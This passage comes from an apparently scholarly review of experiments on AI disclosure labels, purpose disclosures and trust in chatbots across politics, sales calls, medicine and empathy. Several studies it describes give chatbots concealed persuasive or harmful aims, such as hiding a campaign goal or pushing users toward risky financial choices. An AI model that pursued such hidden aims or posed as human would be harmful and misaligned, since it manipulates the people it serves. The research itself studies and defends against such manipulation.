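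Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to machines that are new to them. In the early 1990s even people who used computers every day mostly wrote documents and emails on them, so a computer that taught, tested and praised them was strange. She cites later studies that found social responses to devices that were new at the time, such as a talking navigation system in 2005, and others that found no such responses to more familiar devices. In another study she cites, people chatted with a "friend" chatbot for three weeks and felt less intimacy with it at each session.

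Heyselaar's sorting of technologies into new and familiar looks convenient. She counts a text chatbot from 2003 as no longer novel, though few people had used one then, but a talking navigation system from 2005 as new. She is more persuasive on the limits of her own study. People now expect computers to share data, so participants who gave their ratings on the second machine may have assumed that the first would "see" them, and may have been polite to both. Both of her averages are close to the original polite score and well above the frank one, though scores from Dutch participants in 2022 and Stanford students in the 1990s are hard to compare. The effect may also never have been as large as the first small study suggested, so there may have been less of it to fade.

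Nobody seems to have rerun the politeness or favours experiment with a chatbot built on a large language model. Heyselaar's study leaves open what such a test would find, because its computer called itself "this computer" and used no language that suggested a self or emotions. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that chatbots are still new and send richer social signals than a desktop machine, so the old findings should apply to them. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out a difference that could matter more: the old experiments were mostly single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots can remember a user and adapt to her. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) asks which configurations of a computer lead people to treat it as a social actor again.

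The closest recent test is *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025), in which 1,684 people completed text-based tasks with a conversational AI. Their politeness, measured by the wording of their messages, declined as the conversation went on, and did so faster than in an existing collection of conversations between people. It rose briefly at the start of a second task. Participants stayed polite for longer when the AI's icon was a human face than when it was a robot or there was no icon.

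These results only partly fit Heyselaar's account. If novelty made people polite to machines, those who use AI every day should have been the least polite. Daily users were in fact slightly more polite than the rest after the researchers adjusted for other differences, although they looked less polite before the adjustment. Users may instead be learning manners specific to machines. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised theory in which people with years of experience of such systems develop "human-media" scripts, or routines for dealing with machines, that replace those they learned with people. For example, someone might give a chatbot a brisk "thanks" followed by a string of commands.

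A marketing experiment suggests that social cues still affect current users. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) partly replicated an earlier finding that a chatbot seems more like a social presence when it writes in a personal, conversational style, and that this improves people's attitude to the chatbot's brand. The effects were generally smaller than in the original study.

### Comparing a known machine with a supposed person

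Even if every Stanford result had replicated, the experiments would not show how much it matters that users know they are talking to a machine. Everyone in the politeness study knew that the tutor was a computer, and the groups differed only in which computer asked the questions. The result therefore shows only that this knowledge did not eliminate politeness. Suppose that self-praise from a known computer raised ratings by one point, and that the same words would have raised them by three if people had believed the tutor was human. Knowledge would then have removed two-thirds of the politeness, but the experiment would not have detected this. To measure the effect of knowing, researchers need a comparison group that believes the partner is human.

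Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, noted that many studies of social responses to computers lacked a human comparison group, and that those with one mostly found weaker social behaviour towards computers. In their own experiment, 40 students did a mock job interview over an audio link. All heard the same recording of a man asking ten questions, filtered so that it could pass for either a person on a poor connection or a synthetic voice. The researchers told half the students that the interviewer was human and the other half that it was an artificially intelligent program.

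Students smiled during 13% of their answers to the "human" and 8% of their answers to the "computer". When they ran out of things to say, they made an effort to fill the silence on 47% of the "human" interviewer's questions and 28% of the "computer" interviewer's. Yet they rated the two about equally for likeability and expertise. A job offer at the end improved the ratings of both interviewers and made students more excited, whichever interviewer made it.

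The equal ratings are weak evidence, because the study had less than a 30% chance of detecting the kind of difference it was testing for. Also, only 35% of the students who were told the interviewer was human believed it, compared with 90% of those who were told it was a computer. Aharoni and Fridlund think people treated the interviewer as human for the purposes of the conversation despite their doubts. If so, the students acted on the label even when they didn't believe it, whereas Weizenbaum's secretary did the reverse.

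Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, found a similar gap in typed conversation. A computer gave every participant the same scripted replies, but some believed the replies came from a program and others believed they came from a person next door. Those who thought they were talking to a person did much more to establish a relationship. The results of *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) fit the Stanford theory, but even that paper stresses that people only partly carry over their habits from human conversation.

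Trust is different from smiles and small talk. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 studies that compared a human partner with an artificial one that performed equally well. Its averages estimate the difference between people's responses to a machine and to a person (M − H in the earlier formula), measured in standard deviations. A negative figure means a weaker response to the machine.

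| Response | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generous or helpful behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Rating of the partner's competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Guilt and other moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Rating of the partner's likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Trust, as an attitude | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
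| Confiding | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

People shared less with a machine than with a person and felt less guilt towards it, but they relied on it about as much. The interval for reliance lies within 0.2 standard deviations of zero, so any average effect is smaller than what researchers usually call small. For trust as an attitude, the evidence is consistent with a modest fall. In the worked example with a 100-point scale, M − H was −10 points. An effect of −0.11 would make it about −2, and a notice that resolved an even chance of error would then lower trust by about one point.

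If this pattern holds for chatbots, knowing that the partner is a machine reduces people's sense of obligation to it more than their willingness to depend on it. That could help users a little. The ferry passengers took a worse deal partly to avoid offending the man who offered it, and users who feel no such duty can refuse more easily. *One size fits all?* likewise found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. But users who don't worry about offending a chatbot can still believe its medical advice.

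About three-quarters of the variation in trust ratings between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average combines settings where machines lost trust with others where they probably gained it. The studies date from 2003 to 2024, and many used robots, or people secretly operating the machine. Part of the bias against machines seems to come from their appearance. When the artificial partner looked different from the human one, people rated its competence 0.61 standard deviations lower. When the two looked alike, the gap shrank to 0.17 and was no longer statistically significant, and the gap in likeability nearly disappeared. A notice changes what users know about a chatbot but not how it looks, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide to a notice's effect.

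Studies with language models have so far had mixed results. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people who had entered a lottery for £97 decided how much of a win they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant, and the researchers truthfully told everyone which adviser they had. People preferred the AI's advice, although neither adviser changed how much they gave. Knowing that the adviser was an AI evidently didn't stop people from preferring its advice, but the two advisers also wrote different things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being told.

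Closeness seems more sensitive to the label. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) reports that people felt closer to their partner when a language model wrote the replies than when a person did, but only if the partner was labelled human. Because that label was false for the model's replies, this is another estimate of M − H, not of the effect of an honest notice.

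*Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots* reports an experiment that separated the effect of the chatbot label from that of wording. It varied whether feedback for students came from a chatbot or a human teacher, and whether the wording was polite or direct. Participants judged the source more benevolent when the wording was polite, and less benevolent when the source was a chatbot. A bot-disclosure rule covers only the label, so a company that complies can still write its chatbot's replies as warmly as it likes.

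## Whether naming the AI or naming its purpose weakens persuasion

People's feelings about a chatbot matter to legislators mainly because they affect what the chatbot can persuade people to believe or do. Researchers can measure the effect on beliefs by asking people for their opinion before and after a chatbot argues with them. If a notice protects users from persuasion, those who see it should change their minds less than those who don't.

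### One chatbot, three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. Each participant rated one of 60 policies on sliders from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and then rated it again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal. These instructions and the policies came from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, and that between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

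All participants talked to the same chatbot, and its server had no information about which notice a participant had seen. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. They had to keep the card open for at least ten seconds, and banners above and below the chat repeated the message.

The third group saw a purpose disclosure, which explains what a system's operator wants it to achieve, and for whom. Their card had the same badge and statement, but added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and named the position it would argue for. It also said that the chatbot had instructions not to admit this during the chat, and quoted the opening of those instructions.

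| | No notice | AI label | AI label and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed in at least one message | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Felt deceived by the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

The AI label made no detectable difference to persuasion. After adjustment for starting opinions, the labelled group moved 0.06 points further than the group without a notice (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08). The researchers had decided before the experiment to treat any difference within 3.7 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations, as too small to matter. The whole interval falls inside that range, so the equivalence test succeeded. The 3.7-point limit is fairly generous, at nearly 30% of the 12.6 points by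 which the chatbot moved people who saw no notice. But the interval also rules out a reduction of more than about 2 points, or roughly a sixth of the chatbot's effect.

Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so it didn't fail because they missed it. It probably failed because they already knew the information in it. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label also remembered seeing one. Under the earlier formula for the effect of a notice, information that people already know should change almost nothing. The experiment is more useful for estimating the formula's two extra terms, the effects of reminding people that they are talking to an AI and of making the provider seem honest. Either both effects were tiny, even with a banner in view throughout the chat, or they cancelled out.

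The purpose disclosure cut persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw it looked harder for flaws in the chatbot's arguments and rated it as colder and more manipulative, though they weren't significantly angrier. They also chatted slightly longer, so they didn't resist by leaving early. About a fifth of them failed to recall the disclosure correctly, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it cut persuasion by 8.6 points among those who took it in.

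The disclosure contained several pieces of information, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The sentence about concealment may have mattered a good deal, because orders to hide an aim are suspicious. A campaign that had to disclose its aim would have no reason to give such orders, so a legally required notice might have a weaker effect than this one.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which people had proved easy to persuade, and tested one model with one style of argument. Participants had to complete at least two rounds, whereas a real voter could close the window once she learned that a campaign's chatbot was meant to change her mind. The experiment may therefore understate how much disclosing a chatbot's purpose protects people, since it leaves out those who would have refused to talk.

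### Labels on messages and debates

Written messages allow a better test of whether AI authorship matters, because readers often don't know who wrote them. In July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

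The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Support rose 0.1 points more among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0), and 1.0 points less than among those who saw the human label (interval −2.9 to 0.8). Without a label, 39% of readers thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. Many readers therefore learned something new from the AI label, but it hardly changed how much the message persuaded them.

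Calling the model an "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI. Older readers, however, responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. When the researchers excluded everyone who disbelieved the label they were shown, the overall gap between the AI and human labels widened to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. An AI label may therefore make a message slightly less persuasive, but the reduction would be small compared with the effect of the message itself.

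Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested labels in live conversation. In their study, 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Describing the partner as an "expert" rather than an AI made no significant difference, but the researchers never said the expert was human. In comments afterwards, 45% of the people told they were talking to an expert clearly described a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

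Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a large difference using a similar method. They recruited British and American adults with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and asked each to describe a pandemic conspiracy theory they believed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then debated it with them for three rounds. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI, and others that it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human identities believable, they added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the experiment only during office hours.

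Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points under the AI label and 13 under the human label. It rose by about 1 point in a control group that chatted about the fire service. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine. Participants instead rated the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide.

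This result conflicts less than it seems to with the failure of the AI label in the British experiment, because people in Ballot and colleagues' comparison group believed they were talking to a human. If 98% of an ordinary chatbot's users already know it is an AI, a 5.9-point gap becomes an average effect of about 0.1 points. If only half of them know, the average effect is about 3 points.

The conflict with Boissin and colleagues is harder to explain, because both teams compared an AI with a supposed person. It may be partly due to which participants were analysed. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Judging by the group sizes, that was almost a third of those who would otherwise have been in the human-label group, and those who remained may have been more gullible. If the excluded people's confidence fell by 7 points, as it did under the AI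 label, including them would reduce the gap from 5.9 points to about 4. If their confidence didn't fall at all, the gap would be about 1.7 points.

Boissin and colleagues included people who suspected an AI in their main analysis, which would dilute any effect of the label. They still found no significant difference when they excluded those people. More people dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5% against 42.7%), but accounting for this didn't change the result either.

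Ballot and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Health is more personal than the assassination of President Kennedy, a common topic in earlier debunking experiments, so people may look harder at who is advising them. People may also have grown warier of chatbots since Boissin and colleagues collected their data. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments differed in topic, date and participants, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. In the AI-label group, Claude's messages also imitated a person's blunter style, which may have seemed odd coming from a machine.

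The difference can also favour AI. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view, more willing to share it and less hostile to the other side when they thought it came from an AI. Together, the label experiments suggest that a bot arguing about vaccines can gain influence by posing as a person, which is a good reason to forbid that. They give little reason to expect a notice to make a chatbot less persuasive if its users knew it was an AI when they opened it.

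### Why a purpose can be news when an identity isn't

Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness that someone is trying to influence them, and how. The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright developed the idea in 1994 to explain how people cope with advertising and selling. A shopper may take "that jacket suits you" as a sincere opinion when a stranger in the next changing room says it. If a shop assistant on commission says it, the shopper may recognise a sales technique and discount the compliment, because the assistant has a reason to say it however the jacket looks.

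On this theory, a disclosure changes people's response only if it reveals an intention they hadn't already recognised. As with labels on sponsored articles, people have to realise that a message is meant to influence them before they can resist it for that reason. The words "AI generated" don't reveal that intention. Someone can be certain she is talking to a chatbot and still assume that it is summarising the evidence fairly, because that is what chatbots usually appear to do.

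Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured this awareness with statements such as "My conversation partner was trying to influence my opinion on the policy". The purpose disclosure raised agreement with these statements by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale compared with the AI label alone, which didn't raise it at all. Without a notice, average agreement was already about 4.6, above the middle of the scale, which isn't surprising because the researchers had presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Many people evidently had some suspicion already, but telling them what the chatbot had been instructed to do still halved its persuasive effect.

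The researchers measured awareness after they measured opinions, so they can't prove that awareness changed opinions. People who had resisted the chatbot's arguments might have been more willing afterwards to say it was trying to influence them. Experiments with other kinds of warning also test the theory.

### Warnings about motives, bias and tactics

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave people a general warning about language models. It said that these models can have motives beyond providing accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or another political question with xAI's Grok 4.5. The warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (interval 37% to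 60%).

That proportion is rough. When the researchers averaged the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings removed about 2 points, and the average change without a warning was 8.4. The two averages may weight the topics differently, so the true proportion could be well below half. The warning still clearly reduced persuasion, while general trust in generative AI fell by less than a point out of 100, which was not significant. People can apparently become harder to persuade without trusting AI much less, and that possibility is missing from the five-premise argument for bot disclosure.

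Some participants also learned which side their chatbot would argue for. This made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points, and the warning that named the side reduced it by 3.5. Both estimates were imprecise, so naming the side may still have helped a little. But the result suggests that people mainly need to know that the chatbot may have an agenda, and can then work out which side it is arguing for from what it writes.

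Warnings about bias have a smaller effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans chatted with GPT-4.1 about a mistaken economic belief they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model tried to persuade them of the view held by most academic economists. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read a stronger version, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from that party and details of his donations or remarks.

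The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% and the milder one by 23%. Both reduced it significantly more than an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. People who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more, and there was little sign that they dismissed the chatbot or stopped paying attention. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a similar increase in open disagreement, which fits the theory that people who recognise an agenda examine the arguments more critically.

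Announcing the AI's aim made little difference in one study. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told some believers in conspiracy theories that the AI would try to change their minds. Their confidence in the theories fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 among those who weren't told. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so it doesn't show that the announcement had no effect. However, the researchers estimated a probability of at least 97% that the AI kept at least half of its persuasive effect. Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning reduced the effect much more, to a fall of 3.8 points.

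Suspicion may weaken arguments less when they rest on good evidence. Someone who learns that an AI wants to talk her out of a conspiracy theory can still check its account of what happened, whereas an argument for a housing policy depends more on which facts the speaker selects. Orchinik and Rand also caution that their results on political opinions may not apply to factual beliefs. But the British chatbot also argued from facts and evidence, and disclosing its purpose halved its effect. The difference may therefore come from the subject, the wording of the notices or partly from chance.

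The largest effect comes from an interface that analyses the conversation as it unfolds. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice. The researchers had given the chatbot a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, their interface tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When they clicked on a reply, the interface highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might work on them and which hidden aim it might serve.

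People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. Participants who had the interface also trusted the chatbot's intentions less and, to a lesser extent, were less willing to follow its advice. They confronted it about its motives in under 5% of their messages and carried on without any resistance in 40%. The interface seems to have protected many people who never challenged the chatbot's motives.

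These results support the theory behind purpose disclosure, but they don't show that a one-sentence disclosure at the top of a chat would work as well. The interface combined a warning with explanations, highlighting and a running summary, and the researchers didn't test the parts separately. They also gave the chatbot an aim that was bad for its users. Learning that a chatbot is designed to push you into risky investments is a better reason to ignore it than learning that it is designed to promote a new planning law.

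A chatbot can still persuade people considerably after they have been plainly told its purpose. People who read the British chatbot's instructions before talking to it still moved 6.3 points towards its position. Some of them may have found its arguments sound, and a notice that prevented all persuasion would also keep people from learning anything from the chatbot.

### Objections to disclosing a purpose

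Telling people a chatbot's purpose gives them a reason to doubt everything it writes, including what is true. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot had instructions to be truthful and to present the consensus among economists, so a weaker effect on beliefs meant fewer corrected mistakes. Among people who strongly held a mistaken belief, 34% fully reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the stronger warning about bias.

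The warnings in the same experiment had little to do with the quality of the advice. Democrats read that the model leaned right and Republicans read that it leaned left, although both groups talked to the same model with the same instructions. The warnings reduced persuasion overall, with no significant difference between the parties. A political party could use such warnings, even factually true ones, to turn its supporters against an accurate chatbot.

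The British experiment doesn't settle whether purpose disclosure improves calibration, because the researchers didn't vary the chatbot's accuracy. Its instructions risked making it less accurate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that when Hackenburg and colleagues gave GPT-4o similar instructions, 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Halving such a chatbot's influence would keep people from believing some false claims, but also some true ones.

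People may also get used to the disclosure. All of these warnings worked in a single session, on people who had probably never seen one before. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect may weaken with repetition, and Smith and colleagues cite research on how computer users learn to ignore security warnings. The problem would be worse if the law required every chatbot to disclose its purpose, because users would see the same kind of sentence from a library helping them find a book and a lender trying to get them to borrow more.

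The most serious objection to purpose disclosures is that operators would write their own. Unlike an AI label, which is either true or false, a statement of purpose can be accurate and still reveal very little. For example, a pharmacy whose chatbot favours its own brand of ibuprofen could write that the chatbot "helps customers choose the right product". Honest operators who state their purpose clearly would also face more disapproval. In the British experiment, people who saw the purpose disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in both the United States and Britain judged political outreach less acceptable, and more of a threat to their freedom, when it aimed to persuade them. This disapproval might lead some campaigns to give up persuasive chatbots,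 but it gives the rest a strong reason to describe their purpose vaguely.

DISARM doesn't rely on the operator's description, but only because its makers also built the chatbot. They had it choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply, and the interface displayed this plan. An outsider can't see such a plan and would have to detect manipulation from the text alone. When Smith and colleagues tried this, two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately. A language model given the same task hardly agreed with them.

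A general warning that chatbots can have an agenda doesn't depend on the operator's honesty either. A regulator could write it once, and Orchinik and Rand's results suggest it might work nearly as well as a specific one. But it would appear beside honest chatbots as well as manipulative ones, so it wouldn't help users tell them apart, and people would probably tire of it sooner.

The European Union already requires something like a purpose disclosure for political advertising. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe it, Regulation (EU) 2024/900 requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. Advertisers who use personal data to decide who sees an advertisement must also explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending its approach to them. A campaign's chatbot would then have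 to state who was paying for it, what position it was instructed to promote, and perhaps why it had contacted this voter.

They also argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. An inspector could compare the published purpose with the chatbot's actual instructions. This would work best for campaigns, which usually write their aims into the instructions, and less well for aims that arise in training. For example, a shop that trained its chatbot to give whichever answers led to the most sales could truthfully report that it had never instructed the chatbot to sell anything.

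## Where an AI label does lower trust

Nearly everyone in the British political chats already knew, without the label, that they were talking to an AI. But people often assume that phone calls, replies from a clinic and messages of sympathy come from a person. When researchers label these as AI, trust often falls, and behaviour sometimes changes too. Whether this protects people depends on whether their original trust was misplaced.

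### Sales and service calls

The most dramatic result comes from a lender's sales calls. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) analysed an experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a tightly scripted call from a chatbot or a human worker. The caller offered a loan renewal that *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes as attractive. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. If 20 customers in 100 would have bought from the unidentified bot, about four would have bought from the identified one.

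Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and rated it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Their calls were also shorter, but hang-ups didn't explain the fall in purchases. Purchases fell less when the disclosure came later and among customers who had used AI before.

Luo and colleagues regard the reaction as a prejudice because the bot was objectively competent, but its competence was in selling loans. Sales figures can't show whether a customer who refused a loan because a machine offered it missed a bargain or avoided a debt she didn't need. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a notice can change behaviour, but it does little to show that the change protects anyone. Late disclosure may lose the seller fewer sales because customers have mostly made up their minds by then, in which case it also does less to inform their decision.

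The effect was much smaller when a Chinese freight platform's voice bot rang 11,000 truck drivers to offer them loads. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan randomly assigned the drivers to six versions of the bot. The plain version greeted the driver, called itself the platform's dispatcher and asked about a load on a particular route. Another first introduced itself as an AI. The other four added interjections such as "well", filler words such as "that, uh", or both, and one of those four also said it was an AI.

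Xu, Dai and Yan's online appendix gives the full results. About 85% of drivers responded to the plain bot, and about 35% showed an intention to take the load. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower these rates were for each of the other versions.

| Version of the bot | Responded | Intended to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was an AI | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
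| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Filler words | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and filler words | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, filler words, and said it was an AI | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure reduced the number of drivers who responded by about one in eight, but about as many as before intended to take the load. The 95% interval for the change in intention runs from about −2.4 to 4.0 points, so any loss of willing drivers was small. The drivers who dropped out may never have wanted the load. In the last row, which matters more to a legislator, a bot that disclosed it was an AI but said "uh" like a person won over far more drivers than a plain bot that did not disclose it. A company can therefore obey a disclosure rule and more than offset the effect with a more humanlike voice.

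Several things could explain why disclosure hurt the lender so much more than the freight platform. The lender's headline figure measures purchases, while the freight platform's measures responses to a caller, and responding is much easier than buying. Drivers who said yes also committed to very little, because someone else would call later to agree the price, whereas the lender's customers were deciding whether to borrow. The freight disclosure may also have been less clear. The bot used a Chinese phrase that literally means "intelligent customer service", and in the sample calls it then called itself the dispatcher.

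What the caller asks for probably matters too. Choi and colleagues studied a Chinese online lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers throughout. In the first call they answered, borrowers who spoke to the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay that day. Those who promised were also less likely to keep their word. Human callers took over on the sixth day, but a small gap in repayment remained a year later.

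The debt-collection experiment didn't vary whether the AI identified itself, so the gap may only reflect the AI's lack of skill as a caller. But Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, which fits the earlier finding that people feel less guilt towards artificial partners. If they are right, a label would most weaken requests that rely on a sense of duty. That would help someone whom a charity caller is pressing for money she can't spare, but it would be less helpful to a borrower whose late fees are mounting.

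The sales bot followed a script and is at least seven years old, and the freight bot dates from 2022 or earlier. AI callers have improved a great deal since then. In an experiment with 70,000 job applicants, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a human recruiter. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. This experiment didn't vary disclosure either, but it makes the 79.7% figure a poor guide to how people would react to a good voice agent today. Customers may now expect an AI to be competent, or they may have become more used to hanging up when they hear one.

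### Medical answers

Labels on medical advice have smaller effects, and the experiments give a better idea of whether the lost trust was deserved. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people four online exchanges in which a patient asked about colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux or giving up smoking. Everyone read the same answers, but the researchers told some readers that the answers came from a doctor, others that they came from an AI, and the rest that they came from both together.

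In the first of two studies, readers rated answers labeled as AI 0.28 standard deviations less reliable and 0.27 less empathetic than answers labeled as a doctor's, but just as easy to understand. Adding a doctor's supervision to the AI label didn't improve the ratings. The pattern was the same in the second study, whose sample matched the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. Readers in that study were also less willing to follow the advice when the label mentioned AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

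ChatGPT had written all the answers and a doctor had checked them for accuracy, so the AI label made people less willing to follow sound advice. But the effect may not extend to behaviour. At the end of the second study, people could save a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers, and 18.5% of those shown the AI label did so, compared with 19.3% of those shown the doctor label.

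Reis and colleagues had no unlabelled group, so they couldn't show what a hospital would lose by labelling its messages. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system. They read replies to patient messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect or a scan showing possible cancer. Each reply was written by either doctors or GPT-3.5, and was labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or left unlabelled.

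Patients preferred the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale, whatever the label. The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. If satisfaction stands in for trust and the reminder and honesty effects are small, these two differences correspond to M − H and (1 − p)(M − H) in the earlier formula. That puts p at about 0.3, so patients who saw no label mostly assumed a clinician had written to them. This estimate is very rough because both differences have wide margins of error, but it fits the finding that telling patients a human had written the reply made no significant difference compared with telling them nothing.

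The label gave these patients new information, but it lowered their satisfaction by less than a third as much as the AI's better writing had raised it. Overall, 78% were satisfied with a reply labelled as AI and 81% with an unlabelled one. The seriousness of the topic made no detectable difference.

When Cavalier and colleagues asked patients to rank five possible disclosures, the most popular first choice said that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". Patients may like this wording because it plays down the AI's role. Whether it is true depends on how much of the AI's draft the doctor rewrites, and a doctor who approves a draft after a glance could use the same wording. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that in trials with real patients, clinicians used AI drafts fairly rarely and nearly always edited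 them before sending.

### Sympathy and cooperation

People value a kind message partly because they think someone meant it, so an AI label might do more harm to a sympathetic message than to an informative one. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarises nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants, in which people felt more empathy and support in the same AI-written reply when they believed a human had sent it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues that compared replies written by an AI with replies written by a human. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but this advantage disappeared when people believed the replies came from an AI. When both were labelled accurately, the two did equally well.

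The label has a similar effect on longer exchanges. In the experiment by Kleinert et al., students spent about 15 minutes trading answers to increasingly personal questions. Those who believed their partner was an AI rated their closeness at the end at 3.72 on average, compared with 4.17 for those who believed it was human, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also wrote shorter answers, averaging 182 words instead of 198. But the proportion of words about themselves, their feelings and their relationships was the same, so they were not noticeably more guarded. Their sense of closeness still grew by about a point during the conversation.

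It is hard to say whether the lost closeness was unwarranted. The label corrected a mistake if a student felt comforted because she thought another student had taken the trouble to answer her, but if she just found the words helpful, they were no less helpful coming from a machine. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* suggests that many people care about the source for its own sake. This supports telling them what they are talking to, but it doesn't show that a label protects them from bad advice.

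In economic games, researchers can more easily tell whether distrust was justified, because they can check how the machine behaved. In *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, Petrova (2026) describes experiments in which Fabian Dvorak and colleagues had more than 3,000 people play five games for real money. In some rounds, ChatGPT made one player's decisions and that player kept the winnings.

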